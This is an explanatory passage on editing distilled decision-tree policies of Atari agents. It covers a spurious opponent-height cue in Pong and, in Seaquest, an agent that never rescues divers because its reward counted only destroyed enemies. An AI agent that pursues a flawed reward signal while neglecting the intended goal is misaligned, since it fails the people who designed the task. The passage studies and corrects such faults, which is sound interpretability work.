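In INTERPRETER, a distilled tree for Pong exposed a wrong cue. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are 99.9% correlated in the normal game, and one of the tree's six tests used the opponent's height. The tree played worse in a modified game where the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Kohler and colleagues replaced the opponent's height with the ball's height, without retraining. The edited tree played the normal game as well as before and no longer did worse in the modified one.

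Sometimes the reward is at fault. According to its manual, Seaquest players should rescue divers, but the agent was rewarded only for destroying enemies, not for bringing divers to the surface. Neither the network nor the distilled program reliably rescued divers, and more training on the same reward was unlikely to help. Kohler and colleagues added one line at the top of the program that sends the submarine up when it has a diver. The share of cases in which the program rescued at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

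Such an edit can also create new faults. The diver rule comes before all the other tests, so the submarine will go up even if an enemy is directly above it. Whoever adds a rule like this should run the tree again and repeat any proofs.
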